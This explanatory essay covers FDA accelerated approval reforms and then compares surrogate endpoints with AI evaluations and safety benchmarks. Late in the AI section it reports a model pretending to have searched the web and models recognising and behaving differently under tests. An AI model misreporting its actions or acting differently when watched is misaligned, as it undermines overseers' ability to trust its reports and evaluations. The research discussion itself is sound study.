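A company could claim that its trial had started as soon as it had signed up one hospital. The FDA therefore set out three tests in FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), a draft guidance:

- The trial has a target completion date that a diligent company could meet.
- The company's progress and plans give enough assurance that it will finish on time.
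- The company has started enrolling patients.

To satisfy the second test, the company proposes benchmarks in advance, such as the number of patients enrolled or hospitals taking part. If it misses one, the FDA considers its explanation before deciding whether to approve the drug. Patients in a preliminary dose-finding phase generally don't count as enrolled. If recruitment would be especially difficult after approval, the FDA may require the company to finish enrolling patients first.

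The lymphoma drug pralatrexate shows what the FDA is trying to prevent. It received accelerated approval in 2009 with no confirmatory trial under way. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that doctors began using it routinely, which made it harder to recruit patients for a trial. The company also failed to settle on a dose for combining it with other drugs, and in 2019 it passed the drug to another manufacturer. The FDA and the new owner have agreed on a trial that should finish in 2030, 21 years after approval.

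In the 2025 draft, the FDA says it generally intends to withhold accelerated approval until the confirmatory trial is under way. It allows exceptions for some rare diseases, especially those with very few patients, and for trials that depend on a future event such as an outbreak. AgencyIQ's *FDA’s new accelerated approval guidance offers detail on withdrawals process* notes that the agency had begun asking some companies to have trials under way before approval even before Congress gave it explicit authority.

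For cancer drugs, the FDA's stated preference for randomised trials also helps with recruitment, because one randomised trial can support both accelerated and full approval. The company enrols all the patients, applies for accelerated approval once it has results on tumour shrinkage, and keeps following the same patients to measure survival, so it doesn't need to recruit more. However, control patients may leave the trial to take the drug, which would make a survival benefit harder to detect.

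Most of this guidance is not final. *Here's How FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway Has Evolved Since '24* (Anbil, 2026) reports that the agency had not published a final version of its main guidance by May 2026. The cancer guidance also came out as a draft, in March 2023. The labelling guidance is final, according to Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approval*, but it dates from 2019, before the reforms. Draft status doesn't weaken the FDA's legal powers, and even final guidance isn't binding. But drafts give companies planning a trial less assurance that future officials will apply the same tests.

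### Withdrawals since 2021

Kaltenboeck and colleagues count six withdrawals of accelerated approvals for cancer between 1999 and 2021, and 25 since. The rate rose from about one every four years to about five a year.

The new law can't explain all of the nearly twentyfold rise in withdrawals, because the rise began before Congress passed it. In 2021 the FDA's cancer centre launched Project Confirm, which monitors accelerated approvals, and the agency was already asking companies to give up indications whose trials had failed. There were also more approvals to withdraw, because the FDA granted them about three times as often in the pathway's third decade as in the first two, but that explains only part of the rise.

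Some of the withdrawals followed trials that found no benefit. Gilead, for example, gave up the bladder cancer indication for sacituzumab govitecan after the drug failed to extend survival. Companies have also withdrawn drugs because of harm:

- Voxelotor received accelerated approval for sickle cell disease in 2019 because it raised haemoglobin levels. Pfizer withdrew it in 2024 after later data showed more of the painful crises that the disease causes, and a higher risk of death.
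- Tazemetostat lost its indications for a rare sarcoma and a lymphoma in June 2026, after its confirmatory trial revealed a safety problem, according to the software company IntuitionLabs.

Only one company, Oncopeptides, has contested a withdrawal under the new procedure. It won accelerated approval for melphalan flufenamide (Pepaxto) in February 2021, for patients whose multiple myeloma had resisted several other treatments. In the confirmatory trial, patients on Pepaxto appeared to die sooner than patients on an existing drug. The FDA warned doctors in July 2021. Oncopeptides stopped selling the drug in the United States that October but later decided to keep the approval.

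The FDA formally proposed withdrawal in July 2023 and completed it seven months later. That was much faster than for Makena, but only somewhat faster than for bevacizumab under the old rules. The agency also took two years to move from its warning to the proposal. The delay did little harm because sales had stopped, but a company that kept selling its drug could have earned two more years of revenue before the faster procedure began.

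### Are companies finishing trials sooner?

An analysis cited by Kaltenboeck and colleagues compares cancer indications in two periods.

| Average time from accelerated approval | 1992–2013 | 2014–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| To conversion | 4.3 years | 2.3 years |
| To withdrawal | 9.5 years | 3.2 years |

Part of this large apparent improvement is probably a statistical artefact. Suppose the FDA approves two drugs in 2022, and one converts after two years while the other will convert after eight. An analyst who looks at the end of 2024 sees only the first and reports an average of two years, although the true average is five.

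How large could this effect be? Suppose the two periods refer to when the FDA first approved the drugs, as seems likely, and that nothing has really changed, so conversion still takes 4.3 years on average. Suppose also that approvals were spread evenly over the 11 years from 2014 to 2024 and that every drug eventually converts. If drugs convert at a constant rate, then by the end of 2024:

- 36 per cent of the drugs would still be waiting.
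- The drugs that had converted would have taken an average of only 2.4 years.

In practice, drugs rarely convert to full approval in their first few months, so a more realistic spread of times would give an average of about 3.1 years. More than half of the apparent improvement could therefore have occurred without any company finishing its trial sooner.

The withdrawal figures are even less informative. A drug approved in 2018 and withdrawn by 2024 could not have taken 9.5 years to be withdrawn, so the average for the recent group was almost certain to be lower.

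A fairer comparison would include only drugs approved at least three years ago and measure what share converted within three years, or use methods that count unfinished cases as unfinished. The improvement may well be real. The FDA also reports that the time to verify a cancer drug's benefit has been falling, with a median of about three years. But most of the recent period was before the 2022 law. A drug approved in 2023 would typically convert in 2026, so results for the first approvals under the new rules are only now due.

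### Elamipretide and other exceptions

Elamipretide was a test case for the new requirement in a very rare disease, Barth syndrome. The FDA turned Stealth BioTherapeutics down twice before granting the drug accelerated approval in September 2025, based on its effect on knee muscle strength. The randomised part of the company's trial had found no benefit. In a later phase, all the patients knew they were taking the drug, and they did better than untreated patients from the past.

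The FDA recommended a new trial, but Stealth instead applied again in 2024 with longer-term results from patients who knew they were on the drug. Its chief executive was puzzled by the second rejection because the FDA already had the data on muscle strength, according to Kaltenboeck and colleagues.

Stealth's confirmatory trial had not begun enrolling, and the company had until early 2026 to start. The FDA's draft guidance allows exceptions for diseases this rare. Stealth had planned to pay for its trials by selling the voucher it would get on approval, so insisting on a trial first might have meant that nobody ran one.

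But the evidence was weak, because a strength test depends on how hard the patient tries, and patients who know they are taking a new drug may try harder. The timing also matters more when there are so few patients, since if most of them can get elamipretide from a doctor, few will be left to join a control group. The exception was understandable, but it may leave unanswered whether the drug works.

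The FDA more clearly failed to use its new powers with Elevidys, the gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Ten months after Congress passed the law, the therapy's confirmatory trial missed its main endpoint. That result gave the FDA grounds to begin an expedited withdrawal, or at least to keep the approval conditional. Instead, according to Anbil, Peter Marks, then the head of the FDA's biologics centre, overruled three review teams and two senior officials to give it regular approval for patients who could walk. The FDA did not require another placebo-controlled trial. After patients died of liver failure, it ordered a study of about 200 patients with no control group, which can measure the risk of liver damage but provides little evidence of whether the treatment works.

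### The FDA at the end of 2026

In October 2025 George Tidmarsh, the head of the FDA's drug centre, announced that the agency would review its past accelerated approvals and compare the surrogates with patients' later outcomes. BioCentury's *CDER Director George Tidmarsh’s biomarker comments, in his own words* (2025) reports that the review would cover cancer and other diseases. Tidmarsh also asked companies to stop letting patients in control groups switch to the new drug.

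This public review would be valuable because the FDA has trial data that outside researchers can't easily get. The request about switching is harder to justify for every trial. Preventing patients from switching discourages them from joining, and it may be unethical to withhold a drug already known to help at a later stage of the disease.

Tidmarsh resigned within days of the announcement. Richard Pazdur, who had long led the cancer centre, replaced him and announced his own retirement less than a month later. FDA's *2025 OCE Annual Report* introduces Angelo de Claro as the cancer centre's new director. In September 2026 the government appointed permanent heads for the drug and vaccine centres, according to the Associated Press's *FDA fills four senior roles, including top officials for drugs, vaccines and tobacco* (2026).

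The FDA still has no permanent commissioner. After Marty Makary resigned, Kyle Diamantas ran the agency temporarily from May 2026. The White House withdrew its nomination of Heidi Overton in November, and at the end of that month the health secretary named Sara Brenner acting commissioner. Gardner (2026) reports in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* that some analysts now expect the post to remain without a permanent appointee for the rest of President Trump's term. RAPS's *Sara Brenner to return as acting FDA Commissioner* adds that Jeffrey Vacirca will join as deputy commissioner for drugs.

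These changes matter because the officials who made recent policy have mostly left. In February 2026, Makary and Vinay Prasad announced a policy of generally requiring only one pivotal trial. This changes little for accelerated approval at first, since many of those drugs already reach the market on a single trial. But if that trial measured a surrogate, the confirmatory trial is the only protection against both a chance result and a misleading surrogate.

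The FDA also introduced two routes for very rare diseases. Under one of them, the Rare Disease Evidence Principles announced in September 2025, it may approve a drug based on one well-controlled trial (which can be single-arm) and strong supporting evidence. The disease must have a known genetic cause and generally affect fewer than 1,000 Americans.

Two months later, Makary and Prasad described a "plausible mechanism" pathway for treatments tailored to individual patients, such as a gene-editing drug designed for one baby's mutation. If several patients in a row did well, and tests showed the treatments had reached their targets, the developer could seek approval and keep collecting data afterwards.

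Separate routes make sense where there will never be enough patients for an ordinary trial. The FDA said in its December 2024 draft that it would not consider accelerated approval if an adequate confirmatory trial was not feasible, RAPS reports, so without another route some of these patients might get nothing. But comparing treated patients with the usual course of a disease is convincing only when the effect is large or the course is very predictable. If the FDA uses the new routes for drugs with small effects, doctors may have no way to learn later whether the drugs work.

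### Paying less until the benefit is proven

The reforms did not change the price a company can charge before it confirms a benefit. One proposal would require discounts until then. The drug in our earlier example earns $200 million a year and has a 50 per cent chance of failing its trial, so a year's delay adds $100 million in expected sales. If the company could charge only half price before confirmation, it would earn $100 million that year by delaying and an expected $100 million by finishing the trial on time, so it would gain nothing from the delay.

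By the same reasoning, the price before confirmation should equal the full price multiplied by the chance of success. A drug with a 30 per cent chance would need a 70 per cent discount. This is hard to apply because nobody knows the chance precisely, and the company usually knows more about it than the insurer.

Kaltenboeck and colleagues also describe the objections that a company can raise its list price to make up for the discount and that small companies may need the early revenue to pay for the trial. The second objection is serious for a firm like Stealth but much less so for a large company with other products.

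Insurers could instead pay according to how each patient does. The maker of beti-cel, a gene therapy for an inherited blood disorder, proposed five annual payments totalling $2.1 million. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review found that the therapy would be cost-effective at that price if the company returned 80 per cent of it for patients who still needed blood transfusions. But patients change insurers, companies can go bankrupt before paying refunds, and some companies have cancelled such contracts when their drugs performed badly. These contracts are also least practical for very rare diseases, where they would be most useful, because each insurer has so few patients.

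Some insurers have refused to pay for drugs with accelerated approval. Independence Blue Cross announced that it would not cover them for their first 18 months. This policy takes away the early access that the pathway is meant to provide, and 18 months is often too short for the evidence to arrive, since half of the drugs that converted to regular approval took more than 3.2 years.

### Automatic expiry

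Congress could make accelerated approvals expire after a fixed period unless the company had confirmed a benefit. Under a five-year limit, pralatrexate would have lost its approval in 2014. Companies would have a strong reason to finish their confirmatory trials, and the FDA would no longer have to start a long dispute to remove a drug.

However, a fixed limit would also remove good drugs whose trials take a long time because patients survive for many years. A better version would require the company to apply for renewal, as European regulators do with conditional authorisations, and to justify any delay. The FDA could then keep a promising drug on sale, but it would have to decide to do so rather than let the approval continue by default.

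The main objection to this version is the work it would create. The Trump administration has cut the FDA's staff, and the agency has struggled to sustain programmes that companies' fees don't fund directly. The FDA could reduce the work by reviewing only overdue trials. Kaltenboeck and colleagues similarly suggest starting the withdrawal process whenever a company misses its deadline without an acceptable reason.

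### Better labels and more openness

Many patients, and some of their doctors, don't know when a drug has accelerated approval, even though the label must already disclose it. For cancer drugs, the label may only have to name the surrogate, according to Pink Sheet. A patient who reads that approval was "based on response rate" may not realise that nobody has shown the drug extends life.

Doctors could explain this and ask for consent, as investigators do in trials. But insurers don't pay doctors for the time this would take, and patients with no other treatment may agree whatever they hear. Clearer information would help people choose, especially before a gene therapy, which they can't stop once they've received it, but it would not produce new evidence about the drug.

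The table lists some other proposals that Kaltenboeck and colleagues discuss, with an objection to each.

| Proposal | Objection |
|---|---|
| Rate each drug by how uncertain its benefit is | Insurers may use a poor rating to refuse payment |
| Consult outside advisers on every accelerated approval | Many experts have worked for the companies, and the FDA can ignore their votes |
| Publish a report when a surrogate fails to predict benefit | Much of the data is confidential, so Congress would probably have to change the law |
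| Waive patients' share of the cost | If this covered only accelerated approval, companies would have less reason to seek conversion |

They also suggest that the FDA should state publicly, before the confirmatory trial, how much benefit it expects from a given change in the surrogate. This would have been useful for eteplirsen, where officials disagreed about how much dystrophin a boy needed. The prediction might prove wrong, and the FDA might be reluctant to commit to one. But publishing it would take little effort, and would make it harder for a company to claim after a failed trial that a much smaller effect had been the goal all along.

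## Do the same tests apply to evaluations of AI systems?

Companies that build AI products face a problem much like a drug company's. They want to know whether a new version will help its users, and scoring it on a set of test tasks is quicker than releasing it and watching what happens. This kind of test is called an AI evaluation, and its score is a surrogate for the results users get.

Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, applies trial-level surrogacy to these evaluations. He treats each change to an AI product as a trial and asks whether gains on the evaluation have predicted gains for users. His method suits ordinary product changes, because companies can measure the real outcome many times, but it is much harder to apply to rare and severe harms.

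### Ship, test or kill

Schultzberg's running example is an AI agent that answers customers' support requests. The evaluation measures the share of sample requests that the agent resolves correctly. The real outcome is the share of customers whose problem stays resolved for seven days without help from a human. The company can measure this outcome in an A/B test, a randomised trial in which some customers get the new version of the agent and others get the old one.

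Suppose the company has run 200 such tests. In Schultzberg's invented figures, the average change raised the evaluation score by 0.5 percentage points and the real outcome by 0.05 points. The R² between the two effects is 0.6. For a new change, the best prediction is then:

predicted real gain = 0.05 + 0.093 × (evaluation gain − 0.5)

The prediction has a standard deviation of about 0.22 points. The company ships a change without an A/B test only if the chance that it does not help or does harm is at most 10 per cent. The predicted gain must therefore be at least 0.28 points (1.28 standard deviations), which corresponds to an evaluation gain of 2.94 points. By the same reasoning, the company abandons a change that lowers the evaluation score by more than 3.02 points, and it runs an A/B test on everything in between.

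The threshold of 2.94 is a version of the surrogate threshold effect that also allows for random error in the new evaluation result. The table shows how it depends on R².

| R² | Gain needed to ship | Shipped | Killed | Sent to a live test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 points | 3% | 0.4% | 97% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 points | 14% | 6% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 points | 27% | 16% | 57% |

Even with an R² of 0.6, which would be respectable for a cancer surrogate, the company still has to test four out of five changes.

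The live tests in this example are also noisy. Their typical standard error is 0.3 points, as large as the standard deviation of the true effects, so one live test accounts for half of the variation in those effects. By Schultzberg's formulas, one evaluation result accounts for 48 per cent, so an evaluation with a link this strong would be almost as informative as a live test.

The company has to estimate the link from its own records, which adds error. In simulations with the risk limit set at 5 per cent, 20 per cent of companies with 100 past tests ended up with a rule that exceeded the limit, compared with 6 per cent of those with 400. Incomplete records can cause worse errors. If a company ran live tests only on changes that had already done well on an evaluation, Schultzberg's basic method can give an R² of 1 when the true value is 0.6.

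### When an AI judge is biased

People can't read thousands of sample replies every time a model changes, so companies often use a second AI model to grade them. If the grader makes the same mistakes on the old and new versions, the measured gain is smaller than the real one but still in the right direction. If it grades the new version more harshly, a real improvement can look like a loss.

In Schultzberg's example, the old version resolves 63 per cent of requests and the new one 65 per cent. The judge wrongly passes 5 per cent of bad replies from either version. It correctly passes 90 per cent of the old version's good replies but only 87 per cent of the new version's, perhaps because the new replies have an unfamiliar style.

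| | Old version | New version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests actually resolved | 63% | 65% | +2.0 points |
| Good replies that the judge passes | 56.70% | 56.55% | |
| Bad replies that the judge passes | 1.85% | 1.75% | |
| Score the judge reports | 58.55% | 58.30% | −0.25 points |

Adding more sample requests only makes the wrong answer more precise. The company needs people to mark some replies from both versions so that it can measure the judge's error on each. Schultzberg notes that researchers have already documented that AI judges favour text they generated, which is one cause of such errors.

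### Evidence from real product tests

Schultzberg also tried the method on public data from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article on randomly chosen readers. An AI judge rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and the real outcome was how many people clicked. Across 183 headline changes, R² was 0.023 after correction for random error. A new headline would have needed a gain of 134 points to ship without a test, but the largest possible gain was 100, so none qualified.

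The method correctly rejected a useless surrogate, but we can learn little from this about AI evaluations in general, because Schultzberg deliberately chose an evaluation that didn't match the outcome. A headline can attract clicks by hiding what the article is about.

A better-matched evaluation can predict outcomes much better. *A/B Agent* (2026) describes an AI system that proposes strategies for companies to try in A/B tests. A separate AI model scored the proposals, and its overall scores had a correlation of 0.67 with the live test results (an R² of about 0.45). Its scores for correctness alone had a slightly higher correlation of 0.74.

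Some other high figures are misleading. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) examines AI judges that companies sell to predict which of two web pages will win an A/B test. The new page won in most of the tests in published collections, so a judge that always picks the new page will be right about 75 to 85 per cent of the time but provide no useful information. This problem does not affect a correlation like the one in *A/B Agent*, because a judge that favoured every change equally would have a correlation of zero.

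### Shipping without a test hides later failures

Once a company ships changes on evaluation results alone, it no longer learns how those changes affect users. The link between scores and benefit to users may have been strong when the company measured it, but developers may since have found ways to raise the scores without helping users.

Schultzberg simulated this by having large gains on the evaluation stop leading to real gains partway through. The company kept shipping about 19 of every 150 proposed changes, and 31 per cent of those shipped did no good or made the product worse, although the rule was supposed to keep that share to at most 10 per cent. The company still ran A/B tests on changes with middling scores, but those tests revealed the problem in only 1.7 per cent of simulations.

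His remedy is to A/B test a random sample of the changes the company would have shipped anyway. When the simulated company tested 40 per cent of them, it discovered the problem in 96 per cent of simulations. The sample has to be random because developers who could choose would probably test the changes they were most sure of.

Schultzberg takes his statistics from clinical trials but doesn't discuss drug approval. A drug with regular approval based on a surrogate is the closest equivalent to a change that a company ships without an audit, since nobody has to check later whether it helped. Accelerated approval is stricter in principle than his audits, because every drug approved this way is supposed to have a confirmatory trial.

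His argument also suggests that the FDA could require outcome trials for a random sample of the drugs that receive regular approval based on a validated surrogate. For example, an occasional fracture trial of an osteoporosis drug would show whether bone density still predicts fractures. Such trials are so expensive that the sample would have to be very small.

### Do safety benchmarks predict behaviour in use?

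A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks with a method of scoring the answers. Safety benchmarks typically consist of harmful requests, and a model scores well if it refuses them. Developers cite the results when they release a model, and regulators increasingly refer to them.

Different benchmarks often give conflicting results. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, scored 13 open-source models' answers to five popular safety benchmarks, using all five benchmarks' scoring methods on every answer. One benchmark's method rated 97 per cent of the answers to its own questions unsafe, while another's rated 12 per cent of the same answers unsafe. The safest and least safe models ranked roughly the same under every method, but one model in the middle moved by nine places.

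The benchmarks ranked models similarly for concrete harms such as fraud, but not for privacy, political campaigning or hate. Khan and Hadfield-Menell did not compare the scores with what happens when people use the models. Still, two benchmarks that rank the same models differently can't both predict the same outcome well.

A benchmark score also leaves out how often people make each kind of request. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79 per cent relied mainly on pass or fail rates. They suggest multiplying a model's failure rate by how common the request is in real conversations. One model failed to refuse 2.2 per cent of requests about self-harm and 4.9 per cent of hateful or toxic ones, about twice the rate. Hateful or toxic requests were also nearly three times as common, so users would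 get harmful answers to them about six times as often as to requests about self-harm. This estimate assumes that real requests are as hard to refuse as those in the benchmark.

The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), which compared two ways to predict how often a new model would misbehave. The usual way was to test it on difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The new way was to take a random sample of real conversations with an earlier model, remove the last reply from each, and have the new model write a replacement.

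The researchers looked at types of misbehaviour whose real rate later changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Predictions from the simulated conversations were right about whether the rate would rise or fall in 92 per cent of cases, compared with 54 per cent for the difficult prompts, which is little better than chance. These percentages probably come from fewer than 30 comparisons, because the difficult prompts covered only nine types of misbehaviour and the study had predictions for three releases.

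Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 (on a logarithmic scale) between predicted and actual rates. A high correlation is partly to be expected, because misbehaviour that is common in one model tends to be common in the next. For GPT-5.4, assuming that rates would not change from the previous model gave predictions that were about as good on average. The simulations were more useful for the types of misbehaviour whose rates did change, where they came closer than this assumption in eight of 11 cases.

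The researchers' worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. The model sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for the answer. The researchers predicted this would happen in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but it happened in 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated software and the real product, which they think they can fix.

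Williams and colleagues used the same AI graders to measure misbehaviour before and after release. Their study is therefore good evidence that simulation can predict how a model will behave, but they did not measure whether anyone was harmed.

### Medical benchmarks

In medicine, researchers have compared AI models' benchmark scores with what happens when patients use the same models. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a randomised trial in which members of the public used AI models to work out what was wrong with a patient. The table shows how accuracy fell as the test became more realistic.

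| Test conditions | Correct condition identified |
|---|---|
| Doctors write a complete description, and the model answers once | 95% |
| Users describe the case in their own words, and the model answers once | 83% |
| Users describe the case over a conversation | 64% |
| Users talk to the model and then decide for themselves | 34% |

People who used the models did no better than people who had no access to them.

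A more realistic benchmark could have revealed about half of the fall from 95 to 34 per cent. Raman and colleagues attribute the rest to what people do with the model's advice, which only studies of real users can show. The even split comes from a single trial, and they caution that it may not hold elsewhere.

Raman and colleagues also describe a trial in which health workers preferred the notes they wrote with an AI model's help, but the model did not make them any better at deciding which patients needed tests for conditions such as malaria. The health workers' opinion failed as a surrogate for better care. Raman and colleagues themselves make the comparison with surrogate endpoints, and they recommend testing AI models in stages, as drug companies do, with randomised trials where a benchmark isn't enough to answer the question.

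### The case for benchmarks

A new model has no users before release, so developers must decide whether to release it without measuring user outcomes. Benchmarks are often the only practical evidence they have. Raman and colleagues call benchmarks necessary but not sufficient, and think they work better in fields such as coding, where a test can closely resemble the real task.

A bad benchmark score may be more informative than a good one. If a model misdiagnoses cases that a doctor has described perfectly, it is unlikely to do better with a confused patient's description. A developer can reasonably use a benchmark to rule a model out, even if a high score is not enough to approve it.

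Simulated conversations can't replace the difficult prompts either. Developers need to know how a model responds to dangerous but very rare requests, and a random sample of ordinary conversations will contain few of them.

For many uses there isn't even a suitable benchmark. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) gives the example of a Norwegian public agency choosing a model to advise citizens. The paper proposes comparing models using an AI auditor and an AI judge, but states that the score does not prove that a model is safe in real use. An agency with nothing better could still use the score to choose which model to try first.

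### How AI systems differ from drugs

Schultzberg's method assumes that the next change resembles past ones, which he calls the strongest assumption in his paper. He simulated two kinds of change, small edits to a model's instructions (R² of 0.72) and replacements of the whole model (R² of 0.02). Pooling them gave an R² of 0.27, which described neither kind. When the company used the pooled rule to decide on replacement models, 10.6 per cent of those it shipped did no good or made things worse, above its limit of 5 per cent.

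Medicine has the same difficulty with drugs that work in a new way, as fluoride showed. The difficulty is probably worse for AI because developers replace their models often. A new model may have abilities that no earlier one had, and people may use it for things nobody tried before. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) shows that when users change what they ask in response to a new model, a benchmark with fixed questions may rank two models differently from a live test.

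A drug's chemical composition also stays the same after approval, while companies keep changing their AI products. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an accurate assessment can become misleading within days or weeks. It recommends that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that findings lapse automatically when those conditions change. This resembles the proposal that accelerated approvals should expire, but with a much shorter time limit.

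Rare disasters are the hardest case. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it is about 10 per cent, and developers would need to simulate about 30 million conversations to raise that chance to 95 per cent.

More data would not solve the whole problem, because analysts can estimate trial-level surrogacy only when outcomes differ from one trial to the next. If no model has yet caused a particular kind of disaster, the outcome is the same for all of them, and nobody can tell whether a better score on a safety benchmark makes the disaster less likely. Drug trials can also miss rare side effects, but doctors can stop prescribing a drug after the first few patients are hurt. A single AI failure might harm many people before anyone could respond.

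Unlike a tumour, a model may behave differently because it is being tested. Williams and colleagues had an AI model classify records of its behaviour as coming from tests or real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9 per cent of the records from standard tests and 5.4 per cent of those from real conversations. In some tests designed to detect scheming or cheating, the model's written reasoning also mentioned being evaluated in 1 to 27 per cent of cases, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.02 per cent of real conversations.

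If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the test will overstate the model's safety. This problem could get worse as models become more capable, because they may get better at recognising tests. The nearest medical equivalent is a patient who tries harder on a strength test, as may have happened with elamipretide. Investigators prevent this by not telling patients which treatment they are on. Simulated conversations take a similar approach by giving the model what a real user wrote, and models showed far fewer signs of recognising a test in them than in standard tests.

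AI companies have an easier task than drug companies in one respect. The support agent's real outcome takes seven days to measure, while a survival trial takes years. A company can also give a new version to a small share of its users and reverse the change if it does badly. So there is less excuse for relying on a surrogate when the outcome is quick to measure and mistakes are easy to undo. Companies most need surrogates for disasters, where they can't wait for the outcome, but nobody can validate those surrogates.

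### Would it help to understand how the system works?

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) compare AI benchmarks with crash tests in *Beyond Benchmarks*. If a car protects its passengers in a crash at 100 kilometres an hour, we can expect it to protect them at 60, because engineers know how speed affects the forces involved. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI models. The researchers tested 11 models on harmful requests and found that small changes in wording or formatting that kept the same meaning shifted most models' safety scores by at least 5 percentage points, and one model's by as much as 20.

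They conclude that regulators should not rely on benchmarks at all, and should require human oversight wherever the risks are high. The crash test comparison is good, but the conclusion seems too strong. Doctors use many drugs without fully understanding how they work, because trials have shown that patients benefit. Where a company can measure outcomes repeatedly, it can learn how far to trust an evaluation even without a theory of how the model works.

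Understanding why a model behaves as it does would matter most where outcome data are missing. Suppose a model refuses every dangerous request in a benchmark. If researchers could see why, they might be able to tell whether it had recognised the danger, the style of the question, or the fact that it was being tested. Only the first would be a good reason to expect the same behaviour in use. Researchers with this understanding could also judge whether a new model was similar enough to earlier ones for the old evidence to apply.

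Partial understanding can mislead people, though, as it misled the doctors who prescribed the drugs tested in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. Similarly, someone who could explain why a model refuses some requests would still not know what else it might do.

Reading a model's written reasoning is the closest equivalent most evaluators have, and so far it has helped only a little. In one experiment by Williams and colleagues, predictions of misbehaviour were off by an average factor of 2.5 when graders could read the reasoning and 3.1 when they could not, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers also warn that future models may reason less openly.

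### AI predictions as surrogates in drug trials

AI is also starting to help measure surrogate endpoints in drug trials. In December 2025 the FDA (2025) qualified its first AI tool for drug development, which helps pathologists assess a severe form of fatty liver disease called MASH. It analyses images of liver biopsies and scores the amount of fat, inflammation and scarring. A pathologist then reviews the image and accepts or rejects the scores. The European Union's regulator, the EMA, has also qualified the tool. Its developer renamed it from AIM-NASH to AIM-MASH AI Assist because the disease's name had changed, according to MLO's *PathAI's AIM-MASH AI Assist achieves FDA qualification for MASH clinical trials* (2025).

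The FDA relied on studies showing that pathologists who used the tool agreed with an expert panel about as well as individual pathologists did without it. That is the right test for a tool that reads biopsies, since pathologists often disagree and the tool could make their scores more consistent. The studies don't show that a better biopsy score means fewer cases of liver failure or fewer deaths. If the score is a poor surrogate for those outcomes, reading biopsies more consistently won't fix that.

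A more ambitious idea is to use an AI model's prediction of a patient's long-term outcome as the endpoint. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (Dean, Neufeld and colleagues, 2026) examines when this would work. For example, researchers could train a model on untreated patients to predict heart failure from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. They would then apply the model to ECGs taken before and after a treatment, and count the change in predicted risk as the treatment's effect.

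For this to be valid, the ECG has to capture the treatment's entire effect on the risk of heart failure. This is a version of Prentice's capture criterion, and testing it requires outcomes from treated patients. Even a model that predicts heart failure very accurately can fail it.

Dean and colleagues demonstrate this with simulated patients whose outcome depends on two hidden factors, only one of which the treatment changes. The table compares two measurements. One captures the treated factor poorly and the untreated factor perfectly, and the other does the reverse. The true effect, calculated from their equations, is about 0.66.

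| How well the measurement shows the factor that treatment changes | Accuracy of predictions (R²) | Average error in the estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly | 0.514 | −0.529 |
| Perfectly | 0.515 | −0.010 |

The two models predict outcomes equally well, but the first misses about four fifths of the treatment's effect.

They also tried the method on breast cancer patients who had taken anthracyclines or trastuzumab, which both increase the risk of heart failure but probably in different ways. Given one patient who would develop heart failure and one who would not, their AI model for reading ECGs assigned the higher risk to the right one about 85 per cent of the time. But the change in its predictions matched the known harm from anthracyclines better than the harm from trastuzumab. The researchers suggest that the model is better at detecting the permanent damage that anthracyclines cause.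 The evidence is limited, because only 195 patients had taken trastuzumab and the comparison with other patients was not randomised.

Researchers can correct the error if they know the real outcomes for some of the treated patients. In the simulation, using real outcomes for 5 per cent of the patients reduced the average error from 0.53 to about 0.03, although the estimate from any single trial was still uncertain. With the cancer drugs, Dean and colleagues used real outcomes for half the patients, and the corrected estimates were consistent with the known harm from both drugs. Those outcomes were available because doctors have prescribed both drugs for decades. For a new drug, researchers would have to follow at least some patients until the outcomes occurred.
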